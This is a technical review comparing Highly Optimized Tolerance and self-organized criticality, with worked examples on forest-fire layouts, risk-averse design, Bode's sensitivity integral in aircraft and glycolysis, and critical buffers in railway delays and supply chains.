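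On the grid, the evidence for the second feature comes from flaws in the layout, such as a tree growing in a firebreak, and from changes in the spark distribution. When Carlson and Doyle exposed a layout optimized for bell-curve sparks to uniform ones, the probability of a fire of size c became roughly proportional to c, so large fires were more likely than small ones. A uniform spark hits a patch with probability proportional to its area, and most of the forest was in large patches where sparks had been expected to be rare. Changing the spark distribution has no such effect on the random forest.

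The same thing happens in the worked example. If all three kinds of fire become equally likely, the expected loss is 23.4 under the tailored plan and 8 under the equal split.

Designers can guard against flaws and surprises by accepting a somewhat lower yield. Carlson and Doyle mention that engineers commonly stay somewhat below the density with the highest yield. They also assume in their calculations that the layout is intact when the next spark lands, which is a strong assumption for a forest that nobody repairs.

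### When optimization gives no heavy tail

Optimization alone does not produce a power law. If sparks are equally likely everywhere, the best layout on a large grid uses firebreaks to divide the forest into equal regions, so every fire has the same size. If the designer knows exactly where the next spark will land, leaving that one square bare prevents the fire. Sparks confined to a small area do not produce a heavy tail either, because the designer can concentrate the firebreaks there and nothing outside the area ever burns.

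A heavy tail requires spark probabilities that vary over a very wide range. In the PLR model with b = 2, losses can span a factor of 10,000 only if the probabilities span a factor of a million. Bell-curve, exponential and Cauchy distributions meet this condition because each has a long region where sparks are possible but increasingly rare. Carlson and Doyle used the tail of a bell curve for their main example to emphasize that the input doesn't have to be a power law.

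*Re-inventing Willis*, a survey of power-law models that researchers keep rediscovering, disputes how much this achieves. It rederives HOT from the trade-off between fire damage and the upkeep of fire roads, and argues that Carlson and Doyle obtained a power law only by assuming other power laws. It first counts three such assumptions, then finds that two are enough.

The criticism is partly right. One of the assumed power laws, which relates the width of a patch to its area, is plain geometry. The assumption about sparks matters more. When their density falls exponentially with distance along a line, each tenfold drop in probability takes up the same length of forest, so every order of magnitude of risk is equally common. The input is therefore already scale-free in the relevant sense, even though the density curve is exponential. HOT explains how a designer turns a wide range of probabilities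 into a wide range of losses, but not why the probabilities vary so widely.

### Why there are two exponents

For a two-dimensional forest, the HOT literature contains two different tail exponents, 1/2 and 3/2. With an exponent of 1/2, a fire 100 times as large is 10 times as rare, and the average fire size is infinite unless something caps it. With 3/2, the same fire is 1,000 times as rare, and the average size is finite.

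The value 3/2 comes from *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002), which solves the spatial model exactly. The paper treats the forest as continuous and lets the patch size s vary smoothly from place to place. Where the spark density is p, the loss to fire per unit of area is p × s. Firebreaks add a cost proportional to s^(−1/2), since smaller patches have more edge for their area. The total is lowest when s is proportional to p^(−2/3), the same relation between loss and probability as in the PLR model with b = 2. Equivalently, p is proportional to s^(−3/2).

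The two calculations agree up to this point. They differ in how they get from p to the chance of a fire of at least a given size.

Newman and colleagues sum the probability of a spark over space. A fire has size s or larger if the spark lands where the spark density is below the value p that corresponds to s. For bell-curve sparks in two dimensions, the probability of landing in that outer region is proportional to p. The probability of a fire of size s or larger therefore falls as s^(−3/2), so the tail exponent is 3/2. In d dimensions, the exponent is 1 + 1/d. Simulations on a line of 10,000 cells and a grid of 128 by 128 agreed with the predicted values of 2 and 3/2, respectively.

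Doyle and Carlson instead read p_i as a density over loss size, the probability per hectare of burnt area. A density exponent of 3/2 means a tail exponent of 1/2. In general, the tail exponent is 1/b, or 1/d.

The three fires in the worked example show that the choice matters. The chance of a loss of at least 12.2 is 0.10, and the chance of at least 56.2 is 0.01. The loss rises by a factor of 4.6 while the probability falls by a factor of 10, giving a tail exponent of about 1.5. So the PLR model gives 3/2 when each kind of event is about ten times rarer than the one before. It gives 1/2 only if the kinds of event are spread evenly along the scale of losses, with as many between 1,000 and 1,001 hectares as between 10 and 11.

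Neither value matches the slope of about 1 that Carlson and Doyle had measured in their own simulations of the two-dimensional forest. Newman and colleagues suspect that those simulations had too few data points. They also note that 3/2 is far from the value of 1/2 reported for real forest fires, so the more careful solution of the spatial model made the agreement with data worse. (The main subject of their paper is COLD, in which a designer averse to very large losses cuts the tail short.)

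Manning and colleagues tried to reconcile the two results with a third model. Their forest is a line, and the designer may place a fixed number of infinitely thin cuts on it. Sparks become exponentially rarer with distance from one end. To make the problem solvable, they weight the length of each segment by the chance that a spark lands in it or beyond it. This cost is natural for a chain of web pages, where a reader has to load the early pages to reach the later ones, and they show that it leads to the same layout as the usual cost for very small and very large segments. If lengths are measured in units of the distance over which sparks become e times rarer, the best layout follows a simple rule:

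next length = e^(length) − 1

Starting from a segment of length 0.5, the next five have lengths of 0.65, 0.91, 1.5, 3.4 and 30, and the one after that would be longer than 10^13. While segments are short, each is only slightly longer than the last, so segment length varies almost continuously along the line. The tail exponent in this range is 2, matching the spatial model's 1 + 1/d with d = 1. Once segments are long, each is much longer than the last, and the exponent approaches 1, or 1/d, as in the PLR model. Manning and colleagues call these the dense and sparse resource regimes. A single optimized line has only a few segments in the sparse regime, so they combined many lines with slightly different starting cuts to fill in the tail, and the exponent stayed at 1.

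Manning and colleagues also compared the PLR model directly with the cuts model by laying ten PLR categories end to end along the line, each a quarter as likely as the last. The tail exponent was 2, not the usual PLR value of 1. So the PLR model does not predict 1/d for a single system where the probability of sparks falls off quickly. Manning and colleagues suggest that 1/d appears in real data because records of fires or web traffic mix many separately optimized systems. Doyle and Carlson had made a similar point about their own fits. Nobody optimized all the forests or websites in the data together, but a good fit requires only that deviations from the optimum be roughly uncorrelated between sites.

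This is plausible, but it leaves a gap in the argument for forests. The cuts model covers one dimension, and extending it to two requires fixing the type of layout in advance, for example as a grid. Manning and colleagues also leave a full treatment of mixtures to later work. They favour the PLR model mainly because it has matched data on fires, web traffic and power outages, whereas they know of no clear case where the spatial model's exponent applies. They think the lack of clear cases may be because people seldom record small events, which occur where protection is dense.

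The exponent 1/2 can also arise without any mixture. Newman and colleagues point out that if the spark distribution has a power-law tail, the exponent for fires depends on how fast the sparks thin out. Suppose that the spark density in a two-dimensional forest falls as the inverse cube of the distance from the most dangerous spot. The chance of a spark beyond distance x then falls as 1/x, and the best patch size at that distance is proportional to x². The chance of a fire of at least size s therefore falls as s^(−1/2), as in the PLR model. A slightly different spark distribution would give a different exponent, so a measured tail exponent of 1/2 is compatible with HOT, but optimization alone does not require it. Predicting that exponent would require knowing how the sparks were distributed or how the records combined different forests.

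## What robustness costs, and whether the tail can be cut off cheaply

The heavy tail in HOT depends on what the designer is trying to minimize. In the models so far, the designer minimizes average loss, so one fire of 1,000 hectares counts as much as a thousand fires of one hectare. Carlson and Doyle claimed that trading yield against risk leads "quite generically" to heavy tails. Newman and colleagues replied that this requires a designer who is indifferent to risk. A risk-averse designer can avoid most disasters, and in their forest model this sacrificed little yield. They called this variant of HOT constrained optimization with limited deviations, or COLD.

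Control theory, Doyle's own field, has harsher limits under which a designer can move fragility from one place to another but cannot get rid of it.

### A designer who dislikes disasters

Newman and colleagues compare the HOT forester to a gambler who maximizes expected winnings. Suppose a bet doubles the stake with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses it. Staking everything each round gives the highest average return, but the gambler has a 99.4% chance of being broke after ten rounds. Staking only part of the money each round lowers the average return but avoids ruin.

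To put this caution into the forest model, let s be the share of the forest that a fire burns. The designer now maximizes the average of a utility instead of the average area left standing:

u(s) = (1 − s)^a / a

If a = 1, the utility is the unburnt share, which gives HOT again. If a is below one, each further hectare lost reduces utility by more than the one before. At a = −3, a fire that burns half the forest is about 19 times as bad as one that burns a tenth, compared with five times as bad at a = 1. For any negative a, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad.

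The total area of firebreaks is fixed, so the best layout again equalizes marginal benefits. Where the spark density is p, making a patch slightly larger costs p(1 − s)^(a−1) in expected utility. In two dimensions, it also frees an amount of firebreak proportional to s^(−3/2). The ratio of the two must be the same everywhere:

p × s^(3/2) × (1 − s)^(a−1) = λ

With a = 1 the last factor disappears, which leaves the relation from the spatial HOT model. As in that model, the chance of a fire of at least size s is proportional to p if the sparks follow a bell curve. Therefore

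P(fire ≥ s) ∝ s^(−3/2) × (1 − s)^(1−a)

The first factor is the old power law, and the second cuts it off. At a = −3, the second factor is 0.66 for fires that burn a tenth of the forest, 1/16 for those that burn half, and 1/10,000 for those that burn nine-tenths, so the distribution of small fires is roughly unchanged. At a = −5, the power law holds over only about a fifth of the range of sizes.

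Newman and colleagues also found that the distribution of utilities still has a heavy tail. At a = −3, the probability that a fire does at least a given amount of harm falls as that amount to the power −4/3, in any number of dimensions. The designer has far fewer large fires, but a small number of fires still causes much of the harm, measured in utility.

### The price of a shorter tail

On a grid of 128 by 128 cells with sparks distributed on a bell curve, the average yield was 0.904 for the HOT design, 0.900 for the COLD design with a = −3, and 0.888 for the more cautious COLD design with a = −5. Fires and firebreaks take 9.6% of the forest in the HOT design, and the more cautious COLD design increases that loss by 1.6 percentage points, or a sixth.

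At any HOT optimum, a little extra protection reduces the average loss by the same amount wherever it goes, so moving a little from common fires to rare ones barely raises that loss. The increase grows quickly as the designer moves more.

The earlier PLR example with three kinds of fire shows both effects. Under the plan with the lowest expected loss, the rare fire can reach 56.2. Suppose the designer instead sets a maximum size for every fire and divides the same budget as well as possible within that limit.

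| Largest fire allowed | Expected loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (56.2) | 3.32 | |
| 30 | 3.51 | 6% |
| 20 | 3.83 | 15% |
| 10 | 5.81 | 75% |
| 8 | 8.00 | 141% |

Cutting the largest fire by almost two-thirds raises the expected loss by 15%. Halving it from there raises the loss far more, and no plan within the budget can keep every fire below 8.

Newman and colleagues warn that truncating the tail could reduce average performance more in other models, including the PLR model and forests where firebreaks are expensive. Manning and colleagues' objection to nearly free firebreaks also applies to this grid. They point out that a heavy penalty on large events leaves less protection against small ones and raises the average loss. The yields of 0.900 and 0.888 are therefore good evidence that a designer can truncate the tail, but they don't reliably indicate how much yield a real forest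 would lose.

Newman and colleagues also conjecture that COLD designs are more robust to mistakes. The largest patches are smaller, so if a gap in a firebreak joined two of them, the combined patch would be smaller too. Misplaced sparks would also do less damage. They did not test this, but the PLR example is consistent with the conjecture about sparks. If the probabilities of the common and rare fires are swapped, a limit of 20 reduces the expected loss from about 52 to about 19. In normal conditions, the same limit raises the expected loss by 0.5.

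Whether real systems resemble HOT or COLD depends on who or what optimized them. Newman and colleagues suggest that evolution might maximize yield without risk aversion, although selection over long periods could favour designs that survive rare events.

### Bode's integral

Firebreaks are in place before a fire starts. Many machines and organisms also protect themselves by feedback. They measure an error and act to reduce it, as a thermostat does. In 1945, the engineer Hendrik Bode published a result about feedback amplifiers that implies a limit on what any such system can achieve.

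One can treat a disturbance as a mixture of slow and fast waves. For waves of frequency ω, the sensitivity S(ω) is the size of their effect with feedback divided by its size without feedback. A value of 0.1 means that feedback removes 90% of the effect, and a value of 2 means that feedback doubles it. In the basic case,

∫ ln S(ω) dω = 0, over all frequencies from zero to infinity

The negative area from frequencies where feedback reduces disturbances is equal in size to the positive area from frequencies where it amplifies them. If a controller cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size over a band one unit wide, it must amplify others by 58% over a band five units wide, or by 12% over a band twenty units wide. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing the surface down in one place raises it in another. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover,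 2019) reports that the control engineer Gunter Stein preferred the term "conservation of sensitivity dirt".

Feedback amplifies some disturbances because it acts late. Someone adjusting a shower with a long pipe can easily correct a slow drift in temperature. But if the temperature swings quickly, each correction arrives after the water has started to change in the other direction, and makes the next swing worse.

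The theorem applies to linear systems whose properties do not change over time and which are stable once the feedback is on. For these, the general form is

∫ ln S(ω) dω = π Σ p_i − πK/2

Each p_i is the rate at which an unstable motion would grow without feedback. K depends on how quickly the response around the feedback loop falls at high frequencies, and is zero if the response falls at least as fast as the inverse square of the frequency. In the basic case, both terms are zero.

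In an unstable system, the amplification must exceed the damping. A positive K reduces the amplification required. In an example from Emami-Naeini and de Roover, the total is −π/2, and feedback damps disturbances below a frequency of 1 while never amplifying those above it by more than about 15%. However, sensors and actuators add delays, so the response of a physical loop normally falls off fast enough at high frequencies to make K zero. Even then, a designer could in principle spread the amplification thinly enough over high frequencies to do no harm. Emami-Naeini and de Roover consider this rarely practical, because the controller would have to work at extremely high frequencies.

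Repeating disturbances are a special case because a controller can use the last cycle to predict the next one. Muramatsu (2025), in *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer*, analysed such a controller for nearly periodic disturbances. It can damp them without amplifying anything else, though amplification returns at some frequencies if the settings are poor. The total is negative and equals the value that the general formula gives for a positive K, so the design avoids the trade-off without contradicting Bode's result.

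### Safety margins on an unstable aircraft

The X-29, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings, shows how the integral affects safety margins. Without feedback, its nose would pitch up or down at a rate that grew exponentially. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, re-examines a simple calculation by Stein. It assumes that feedback works well up to a frequency Ω₁, and that the hardware can respond as intended up to a higher frequency Ω_a, so all the amplification has to fit below Ω_a. The highest value of S is then about

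exp[(πp + Ω₁) / Ω_a]

For the X-29, p was 6 per second, Ω₁ was 3 radians per second, and Ω_a was 40. These values give a peak of 1.73, whereas a stable aircraft with the same hardware would have a peak of 1.08.

A high peak also means that the system is close to instability, since the inverse of the peak measures that distance. A small error in the designer's model of the aircraft can then be enough to make it unstable. Engineers guard against such errors with safety margins. A typical rule for flight control is that the aircraft must stay stable if the feedback doubles in strength or if its phase slips by up to 45 degrees. A peak below 1.31 would guarantee the phase requirement. Stein's formula implies that an aircraft as unstable as the X-29 would need hardware about twice as fast to reach that value.

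The X-29 flew with an exemption from the usual margins. Stein recalled that design teams spent years arguing about what the others were doing wrong, although a short calculation would have shown that the aircraft would be marginal. Grauer agrees about the trade-off but found the formula too imprecise to set margins. The usable frequency range depends on the control software as well as the hardware. For the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft, estimates based on the hardware alone understated the peak, but detailed models still showed acceptable margins.

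### Energy supply in a cell

A similar problem arises in glycolysis, the breakdown of glucose that supplies cells with the energy carrier ATP. Under some conditions the concentrations of ATP and other chemicals in the pathway oscillate, and researchers have debated why since the 1960s. Chandra (2009) mentions proposals that oscillation saves energy and the common view that it is a "frozen accident" of evolution. Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011), in *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency*, argue that the oscillation is a side effect of controlling ATP tightly with few enzymes.

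Glycolysis uses two molecules of ATP in its early steps and makes four in its later ones. The main feedback is that high ATP inhibits PFK, an enzyme in the early steps. When the cell needs more energy, ATP falls and PFK speeds up. But the early steps consume ATP, so the correction at first worsens the shortage. If the later steps are slow, intermediate products build up and then yield a surplus of ATP. The surplus slows PFK too much, which causes another shortage, and the cycle repeats.

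Chandra and colleagues reduce this to a model with two quantities, ATP and a single pool of intermediates. Three parameters matter here. The strength of the feedback on PFK is h. The speed of the later steps is k, which rises with the amount and efficiency of their enzymes. ATP also inhibits PK, an enzyme in the later part, with strength g. For small changes, a 1% rise in demand eventually lowers ATP by 1/(h − 1) percent, so stronger feedback keeps the level steadier. The system is stable only if

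0 < h − 1 < k + 2g

With k = 3 and g = 0, a 1% rise in demand lowers ATP by 1% when h = 2. When h = 3, it lowers ATP by 0.5%, after larger temporary fluctuations. When h = 4, the shortfall would be 0.33%, but the system has reached the limit and keeps oscillating.

A more sophisticated linear controller would not solve this. Because the correction starts in the wrong direction, a stricter version of Bode's integral applies, in which amplification at high frequencies hardly counts. The cell therefore cannot spread the amplification thinly over a wide range of frequencies. Chandra and colleagues derive a minimum for the peak of S that holds for any linear feedback from ATP to PFK, however complex. The table applies their two formulas to four cases.

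| Speed of later steps (k) | Second feedback (g) | ATP shortfall at the limit of stability, for 1% more demand | Lowest possible peak of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 2.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33% | 1.62 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33% | 1.55 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2% | 1.37 |

A cell can lower both numbers by making more enzyme or using one with more complex regulation. Feedback from the intermediate products can loosen the limits further but reduces efficiency somewhat. Real cells seem to do some of this. Most estimates put h − 1 below 2g, which keeps the model stable however slow the later steps become.

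Chandra and colleagues tried to create the worst case in yeast. They grew cells in ethanol, which lowers the levels of the relevant enzymes, starved them briefly, and then switched them to glucose without oxygen. Some of these cells, but none of those grown in glucose, fluctuated before settling down, with a period of about 36 seconds, like the oscillations in dense suspensions of yeast. No single cell kept oscillating in any condition they tried. Researchers have seen spontaneous sustained oscillations only in dense suspensions and in extracts from broken cells. The result is in the predicted direction, but it also suggests that intact cells stay some way from the limit.

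It is also unclear how much harm the oscillations do. Chandra and colleagues note that even a temporary lack of ATP can kill a cell. In a separate model of glycolysis, Gehrmann (2011) found that the stationary level of ATP stays constant when supply or demand changes, even with oscillations and random noise.

### Robustness and responsiveness in networks

Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, prove a trade-off for linear networks of any size. In their model, each node changes at a rate that depends on the current state of its neighbours, and some nodes also receive outside signals. They measure robustness by the stability radius r, the size of the smallest change to the connections that would make the network unstable. Responsiveness is the average strength of the network's reaction to the signals, added up over time. If influence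 between nodes is equally strong in both directions, then

responsiveness ≤ (share of nodes that receive signals) × 1/(2r)

The simplest case is a single node that returns to rest at rate r after a push. If r doubles, the node is twice as far from instability, but each push fades twice as fast, so the total response halves. The two sides of the formula are equal here. One-way connections raise the upper limit because a signal can grow for a while before it dies out.

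The formula also implies that a growing network must become less responsive or more fragile if the number of nodes receiving signals stays the same. Pasqualetti and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations. Model ecosystems became more responsive and more fragile as an algorithm rewired them to increase the total abundance of species. In a model of 100 vehicles following a leader, both properties increased with speed.

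The theorem is valid, but its importance depends on whether the system should be responsive. Pasqualetti and colleagues acknowledge that the same measure describes how strongly a network amplifies random noise. A brain area that has to produce large movements from small signals needs a high value, while a power grid that should ignore small fluctuations needs a low one. For a system like the grid, a larger r both increases robustness and reduces noise. The theorem also holds only for linear networks, or for small movements around an equilibrium.

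### Theorems and budgets

None of these theorems makes the heavy tail in HOT unavoidable. The tail comes from a budget and the decision to minimize average loss, and a designer can change either. In the PLR model, a larger budget reduces every loss. A limit on the worst case shortens the tail, and a mild limit raises average loss only slightly. Bode's integral contains no probabilities, so it does not predict how often losses of a given size occur. It supports the claim that protection against some disturbances creates weakness against others, but HOT is also meant to explain the heavy tail.

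Where Bode's conditions hold, no controller can change the total, so Doyle's side is right that this part of the fragility can only be moved. But how much harm it does still depends largely on the resources available. Faster hardware would have lowered the X-29's peak, and more enzyme lowers the cell's. Information about the future also helps. Chandra and colleagues mention daily rhythms, which let organisms prepare for predictable changes, and sight and hearing, which give warning from a distance. A designer can also put the amplification at frequencies where disturbances are rare, which does little harm as long as they stay rare but leaves the system exposed if they do not.

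Safety margins work best against errors of a known kind. A rule that no fire may exceed 20 limits every kind of fire the designer listed, even if the designer got its probability wrong. Some margins also cover causes that nobody listed. Smaller patches, for example, limit a fire whether it starts from lightning or a fallen power line. But they do nothing against a fire that can jump the firebreaks, which would require a different and perhaps much more expensive defence. The owner pays for any margin every year, while the benefit may not come for decades, so competition can lead owners to cut even a cheap margin.

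## Many optimizers at once: positions between the two accounts

SOC and HOT can describe the same system at different times. Carlson and Doyle reported in 1999 that a designed sandpile slowly decays to the SOC state if nobody repairs it. This is probably because avalanches fill in its barriers, which are rows of empty cells. Every avalanche that reaches a barrier leaves grains in it, and the pile cannot empty the row again on its own because toppling never leaves two neighbouring cells empty. Similarly, a designed forest keeps its firebreaks only if foresters clear them as fast as they grow over.

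Optimizing density alone takes a random forest to the critical point. Carlson and Doyle therefore suggest that primitive systems might evolve to criticality in this way, without SOC, until a little more design moves them away from it.

In both accounts, a system has at most one designer. A power grid or the internet has many, each responsible for one part and mainly interested in how that part performs. To study such systems, one group of researchers divided the HOT forest among competing owners. Another argued that competition wears away safety margins until the whole system is critical.

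### A forest with many owners

Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011), in *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, divided a forest of 128 by 128 cells into equal square plots, each with one owner, and varied the number of owners from 1 to 16,384 (one per cell). Each owner chooses where to plant on their plot to maximize the expected number of their trees that survive a spark, minus a cost c for each tree planted. Fire can spread across plot boundaries. The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, a layout in which no owner can gain by replanting while the others leave their plots unchanged. With one owner, the model is the same as HOT.

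A one-dimensional version, which they solved on paper, shows what goes wrong. Take a line of N cells with sparks equally likely everywhere, and plant runs of k trees with one bare cell between runs. The gaps take up 1/(k + 1) of the land, and each tree burns with probability k/N, because a spark anywhere in its run destroys it. The payoff to a single owner of the whole line is

W(k) = N × k/(k + 1) × (1 − k/N − c)

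which is highest when k = √(N(1 − c) + 1) − 1. The best run therefore grows as the square root of N.

If every cell has its own owner, each owner plants if their tree's chance of survival is greater than its cost, c, so runs can grow to N(1 − c) trees. An owner leaves a cell empty only if planting there would join two runs into one of about that length or longer. Equilibrium runs are therefore roughly half to all of that length, and grow in proportion to N.

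With 10,000 cells and a cost of 0.5, a single owner plants runs of about 70 trees and earns about 4,860. Separate owners end up with runs of 2,500 to 5,000 trees. Together they earn about 2,500 in the best equilibrium and nothing in the worst. They leave fewer cells bare because an owner who does so gives up a tree, while the neighbours get the protection.

### What happens on the grid

The two-dimensional forest has too many possible layouts for an exact solution. Vorobeychik and colleagues started with bare land and repeatedly let each owner in turn replant their plot in roughly the best way given what the others had done. Sparks were most likely in the top left corner, and the researchers varied how quickly that likelihood fell with distance from the corner.

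When planting is free, the owners' total payoff falls only slightly while there are fewer than 256 of them, especially if the sparks are widely spread. It is close to zero by 4,096 owners. Planting costs make the decline less steep because they discourage owners from filling every cell.

The density of trees fell as owners were added, until there were 1,024. The researchers had expected it to rise, as on the line. An owner far from the dangerous corner has no reason to trust the neighbours' firebreaks, so they build some on their own land, where a single owner of the whole forest would have built none. Neighbours often end up sharing a firebreak that benefits both, without negotiating.

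Such firebreaks take up a larger share of the land as plots shrink. One bare line along every boundary would cover about 5% of the land with 16 owners, 22% with 256, 43% with 1,024 and 74% with 4,096, when each owner has only four cells. At that point most owners stop building firebreaks, which remain worthwhile only for those closest to the dangerous corner.

Since owners protect their own plots, the firebreaks are no longer concentrated where sparks are most likely to land. Vorobeychik and colleagues measured this by dividing the chance that a spark lands on a bare cell by the share of cells that are bare. The ratio is 1 if the locations of bare cells and sparks are unrelated. It is high for a single owner and falls towards 1 as owners are added. With 16 owners, the firebreaks are already spread almost evenly.

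This makes the forest less sensitive to a change in the sparks. When the researchers moved the centre of the sparks to random places, forests with between 16 and 1,024 owners coped much better than the single-owner forest. With the original sparks, forests in the lower part of this range also did nearly as well as the single-owner forest, so they are robust without being very fragile.

Evenly spaced firebreaks take up little of a large grid, which makes that result less surprising. Three bare rows and three bare columns would give a yield of at least 0.89 here wherever the sparks landed, and dividing the forest among owners spreads the firebreaks in a similar way. If firebreaks took up a larger share of the grid, spacing them evenly would reduce the yield more under the expected sparks, and the middle range might look much less attractive.

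Large fires also become more common as the number of owners grows, and the size that one fire in ten exceeds rises steadily. This could not happen if every plot had a complete firebreak around it, which means that many of the firebreaks must have gaps. With 16 owners, fire sizes still roughly follow a power law, but with many more owners they clearly depart from one.

Adding owners gives the forest the evenly spread gaps and larger fires of the SOC forest, but does not take it to a critical point. When planting is free and each cell has its own owner, the only equilibria have a tree in every cell or in all but one. This density is far above the critical value of 0.593, so almost any spark burns everything. In the SOC forest, a large fire thins the trees and brings the density back down. Here the owners choose a layout for a single spark, and nothing lowers the density afterwards. Selfish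 optimization can therefore push a system past its critical point, and some other force is needed to bring it back.

### Trains without slack

*Critical fragility in socio-technical systems* (Moran, Pijpers and colleagues, 2023) argues that efficiency-seeking pushes transport networks, supply chains and other scheduled systems towards a critical point. A train, for example, may have to wait for a crew that is still on another train. Longer stops and spare crews absorb such delays but cost money. After a long period without trouble they look like waste, so operators remove them, and competition makes it hard for any one company to keep them. The economist Hyman Minsky similarly argued that financial crises happen because people gradually remove safeguards as they forget the last crash.

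An example from the Dutch railways shows the kind of failure they have in mind. On 3 February 2012, winter weather caused scattered delays early in the morning. The delays grew during the day until controllers lost track of the situation and a large part of the network shut down.

The delay model behind the argument comes from Moran, Romeijnders and colleagues (2023), in *Timeliness criticality in complex systems*. It has many tasks, which repeat in rounds. In each round, every task goes through four steps:

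1. It waits for K tasks from the previous round, chosen at random.
2. It inherits the longest of their delays.
3. A time buffer B absorbs up to B of that delay.
4. A new random delay is added, with an average of 1 and an exponential distribution.

For example, suppose B is 2 and a train waits for three others that are 0.5, 1.2 and 3.1 minutes late. The train inherits 3.1 minutes, and the buffer reduces this to 1.1. If its own doors then jam for 0.4 minutes, it leaves 1.5 minutes late.

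Whether delays die out depends on B and K. Suppose that they have settled into a steady pattern in which the chance of a delay longer than τ falls as e^(−ατ) for large τ. Taking the worst of K delays multiplies this chance by K. The buffer multiplies it by e^(−αB), and the new random delay by 1/(1 − α). For the pattern to stay the same in the next round, these factors must cancel:

K e^(−αB) / (1 − α) = 1

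If B is too small, no α satisfies this equation, and delays can never settle. The smallest B that works is the critical buffer B_c, which is given by

B_c e^(1 − B_c) = 1/K

taking the solution that is at least 1. For K = 1, B_c is 1, so the buffer only has to match the average new delay. It is 2.7 for K = 2, 4.0 for K = 5 and 7.6 for K = 100. Waiting for several others requires a much larger buffer because the slowest of them sets the pace, but after that the requirement grows only about as fast as the logarithm of K.

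Below the critical buffer, the average delay grows without limit, by B_c − B each round. With K = 5 and a buffer of 3, that is about one minute per round. Well above the critical buffer, delays stay small. Just above it, the average delay is usually low but sometimes climbs and stays high for a long time. The durations of these episodes approach a power law with a tail exponent of 1/2, and their sizes have an even heavier tail.

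In simulations with 10,000 tasks and K = 5, the critical buffer was about 3.67 instead of 3.99, a gap that Moran and colleagues attribute to the limited number of tasks. They also ran the model on records of who met whom in a high school and a workplace, because detailed supply chain data are hard to obtain and seldom include inventories. A critical buffer appeared there too, so the transition does not need a perfectly regular network, although delays grew more slowly just below the critical buffer than in the simple model. The delays were still simulated, so the result is not evidence that any actual railway or supply chain is near its critical buffer.

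### Inventories in a supply chain

Bak and three co-authors proposed a self-organized critical model of production in 1993. Bouchaud (2024), in *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, admires the idea but finds the model artificial, because its production rules seem chosen to make it critical and it does not explain how real supply chains would become critical.

Martin, Moran and colleagues (2026) offer a more realistic version in *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks*. Each firm makes one product and needs inputs from K suppliers. One input cannot replace another, so the scarcest one limits production. Firms order enough for their planned output plus a safety stock κ, measured in periods of production. With κ = 0, they hold only what they need for the next period. Stocks partly perish, and suppliers who cannot fill every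 order divide what they have in proportion to the orders. Each firm's productivity varies randomly, independently of the others, with amplitude σ.

A firm with a bad period leaves its customers short, and they may then leave their own customers short, so independent shocks do not largely cancel out as one would expect in a big economy. For a given σ there is a critical safety stock. Above it, output fluctuates around a steady level, and the fluctuations grow without limit as stocks are cut towards the critical value. Below it, a large economy almost certainly collapses at some point. If σ is above about 1, even very large stocks do not seem to prevent collapse.

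A test with small disturbances would miss the danger. Martin and colleagues find that when the economy's stocks are below the critical level, it can still recover from a small disturbance to all firms at once, but a cascade of shortages that starts with particular firms destroys it.

Larger stocks are not always safer either. Replacing perished goods uses up production, and the economy can sustain this only if

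κ < (z/K − 1)/ψ

where z is average productivity and ψ is the share of stock that perishes each period. If z is three times K and a tenth of the stock perishes, the limit is 20 periods. In some versions of the model, large stocks cause instability even below this limit.

If firms have enough alternative suppliers and can switch to them before a shortage spreads, the fragile region disappears. Martin and colleagues cite a study of French firms during the Covid-19 pandemic, which found that firms with small inventories or few alternative suppliers lost more output. This supports the claim that buffers protect the firms that hold them, but it does not show that the French economy was near a critical point, because buffers would also help far from one.

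### Does trimming stop at the critical point?

The delay and inventory models both show that a critical buffer exists, but not that anyone would choose it, because the modeller sets B or κ. Martin and colleagues state that they argue for the drift towards criticality without modelling the inventory costs that are supposed to cause it.

Bouchaud describes the missing step as a cycle. While buffers are large, cutting them causes only small, occasional disruptions, so operators feel justified in cutting further. Eventually a major breakdown occurs, regulators restore some of the buffers, and the cutting starts again. Researchers have made a related argument about power grids, whose operators reinforce lines after blackouts.

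If this is right, such systems pass through the critical point repeatedly without staying there, and their cascade sizes should follow a different distribution. Bouchaud works this out for a sandpile that steepens steadily until it collapses and then starts again from flat. The tail exponent would be 1/2 at a fixed critical point, but it is 1 over the cycle because the record mixes cascades from many slopes. The complete collapses also form a separate group of very large events, which are more common than expected from the power law.

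The assumption that operators keep cutting until the breakdown is questionable, because in the inventory model fluctuations grow well before the critical point, which gives firms a warning. A firm that pays for its own shortages would eventually lose more from them than it saves on storage, and would stop cutting. Where it stops depends on those two costs. It would go all the way to the critical point only if most of the damage fell on others, storage was very expensive, or it failed to notice the warning. All three are plausible in some industries, but none follows from competition alone.

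The evidence is also thin. Bouchaud acknowledges in his 2026 review that data have not yet unambiguously confirmed a precise prediction from any of these models. The most suggestive number he cites is a branching ratio of about 0.9 for price increases that lead other firms to raise their prices, which is near but below the critical value. Moran and colleagues point to growth figures for the Dutch economy that vary more than one would expect from a sum of many independent parts. But such variation could also arise because a few firms are so large that their individual fortunes move the whole economy, or because firms keep overreacting to one another in cycles that never settle. Bouchaud notes that such cycles need not involve a critical point or produce power laws or long-lasting correlations.

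### Two kinds of optimization

Bouchaud's 2026 review credits Carlson and Doyle with the general lesson that efficiency and resilience may be incompatible. This is a loose reading of HOT. Carlson and Doyle's designer decides where to put a fixed amount of protection, whereas the operators in the buffer story reduce the total amount, partly because much of the resulting harm falls on others.

A HOT forest is vulnerable mainly to sparks in unexpected places or gaps in its firebreaks, but an ordinary delay at an ordinary station can cause a network at its critical buffer to break down. Knowing where delays are likely would help a HOT designer, whereas the network needs more slack or a rule that makes operators pay for the delays they pass on.

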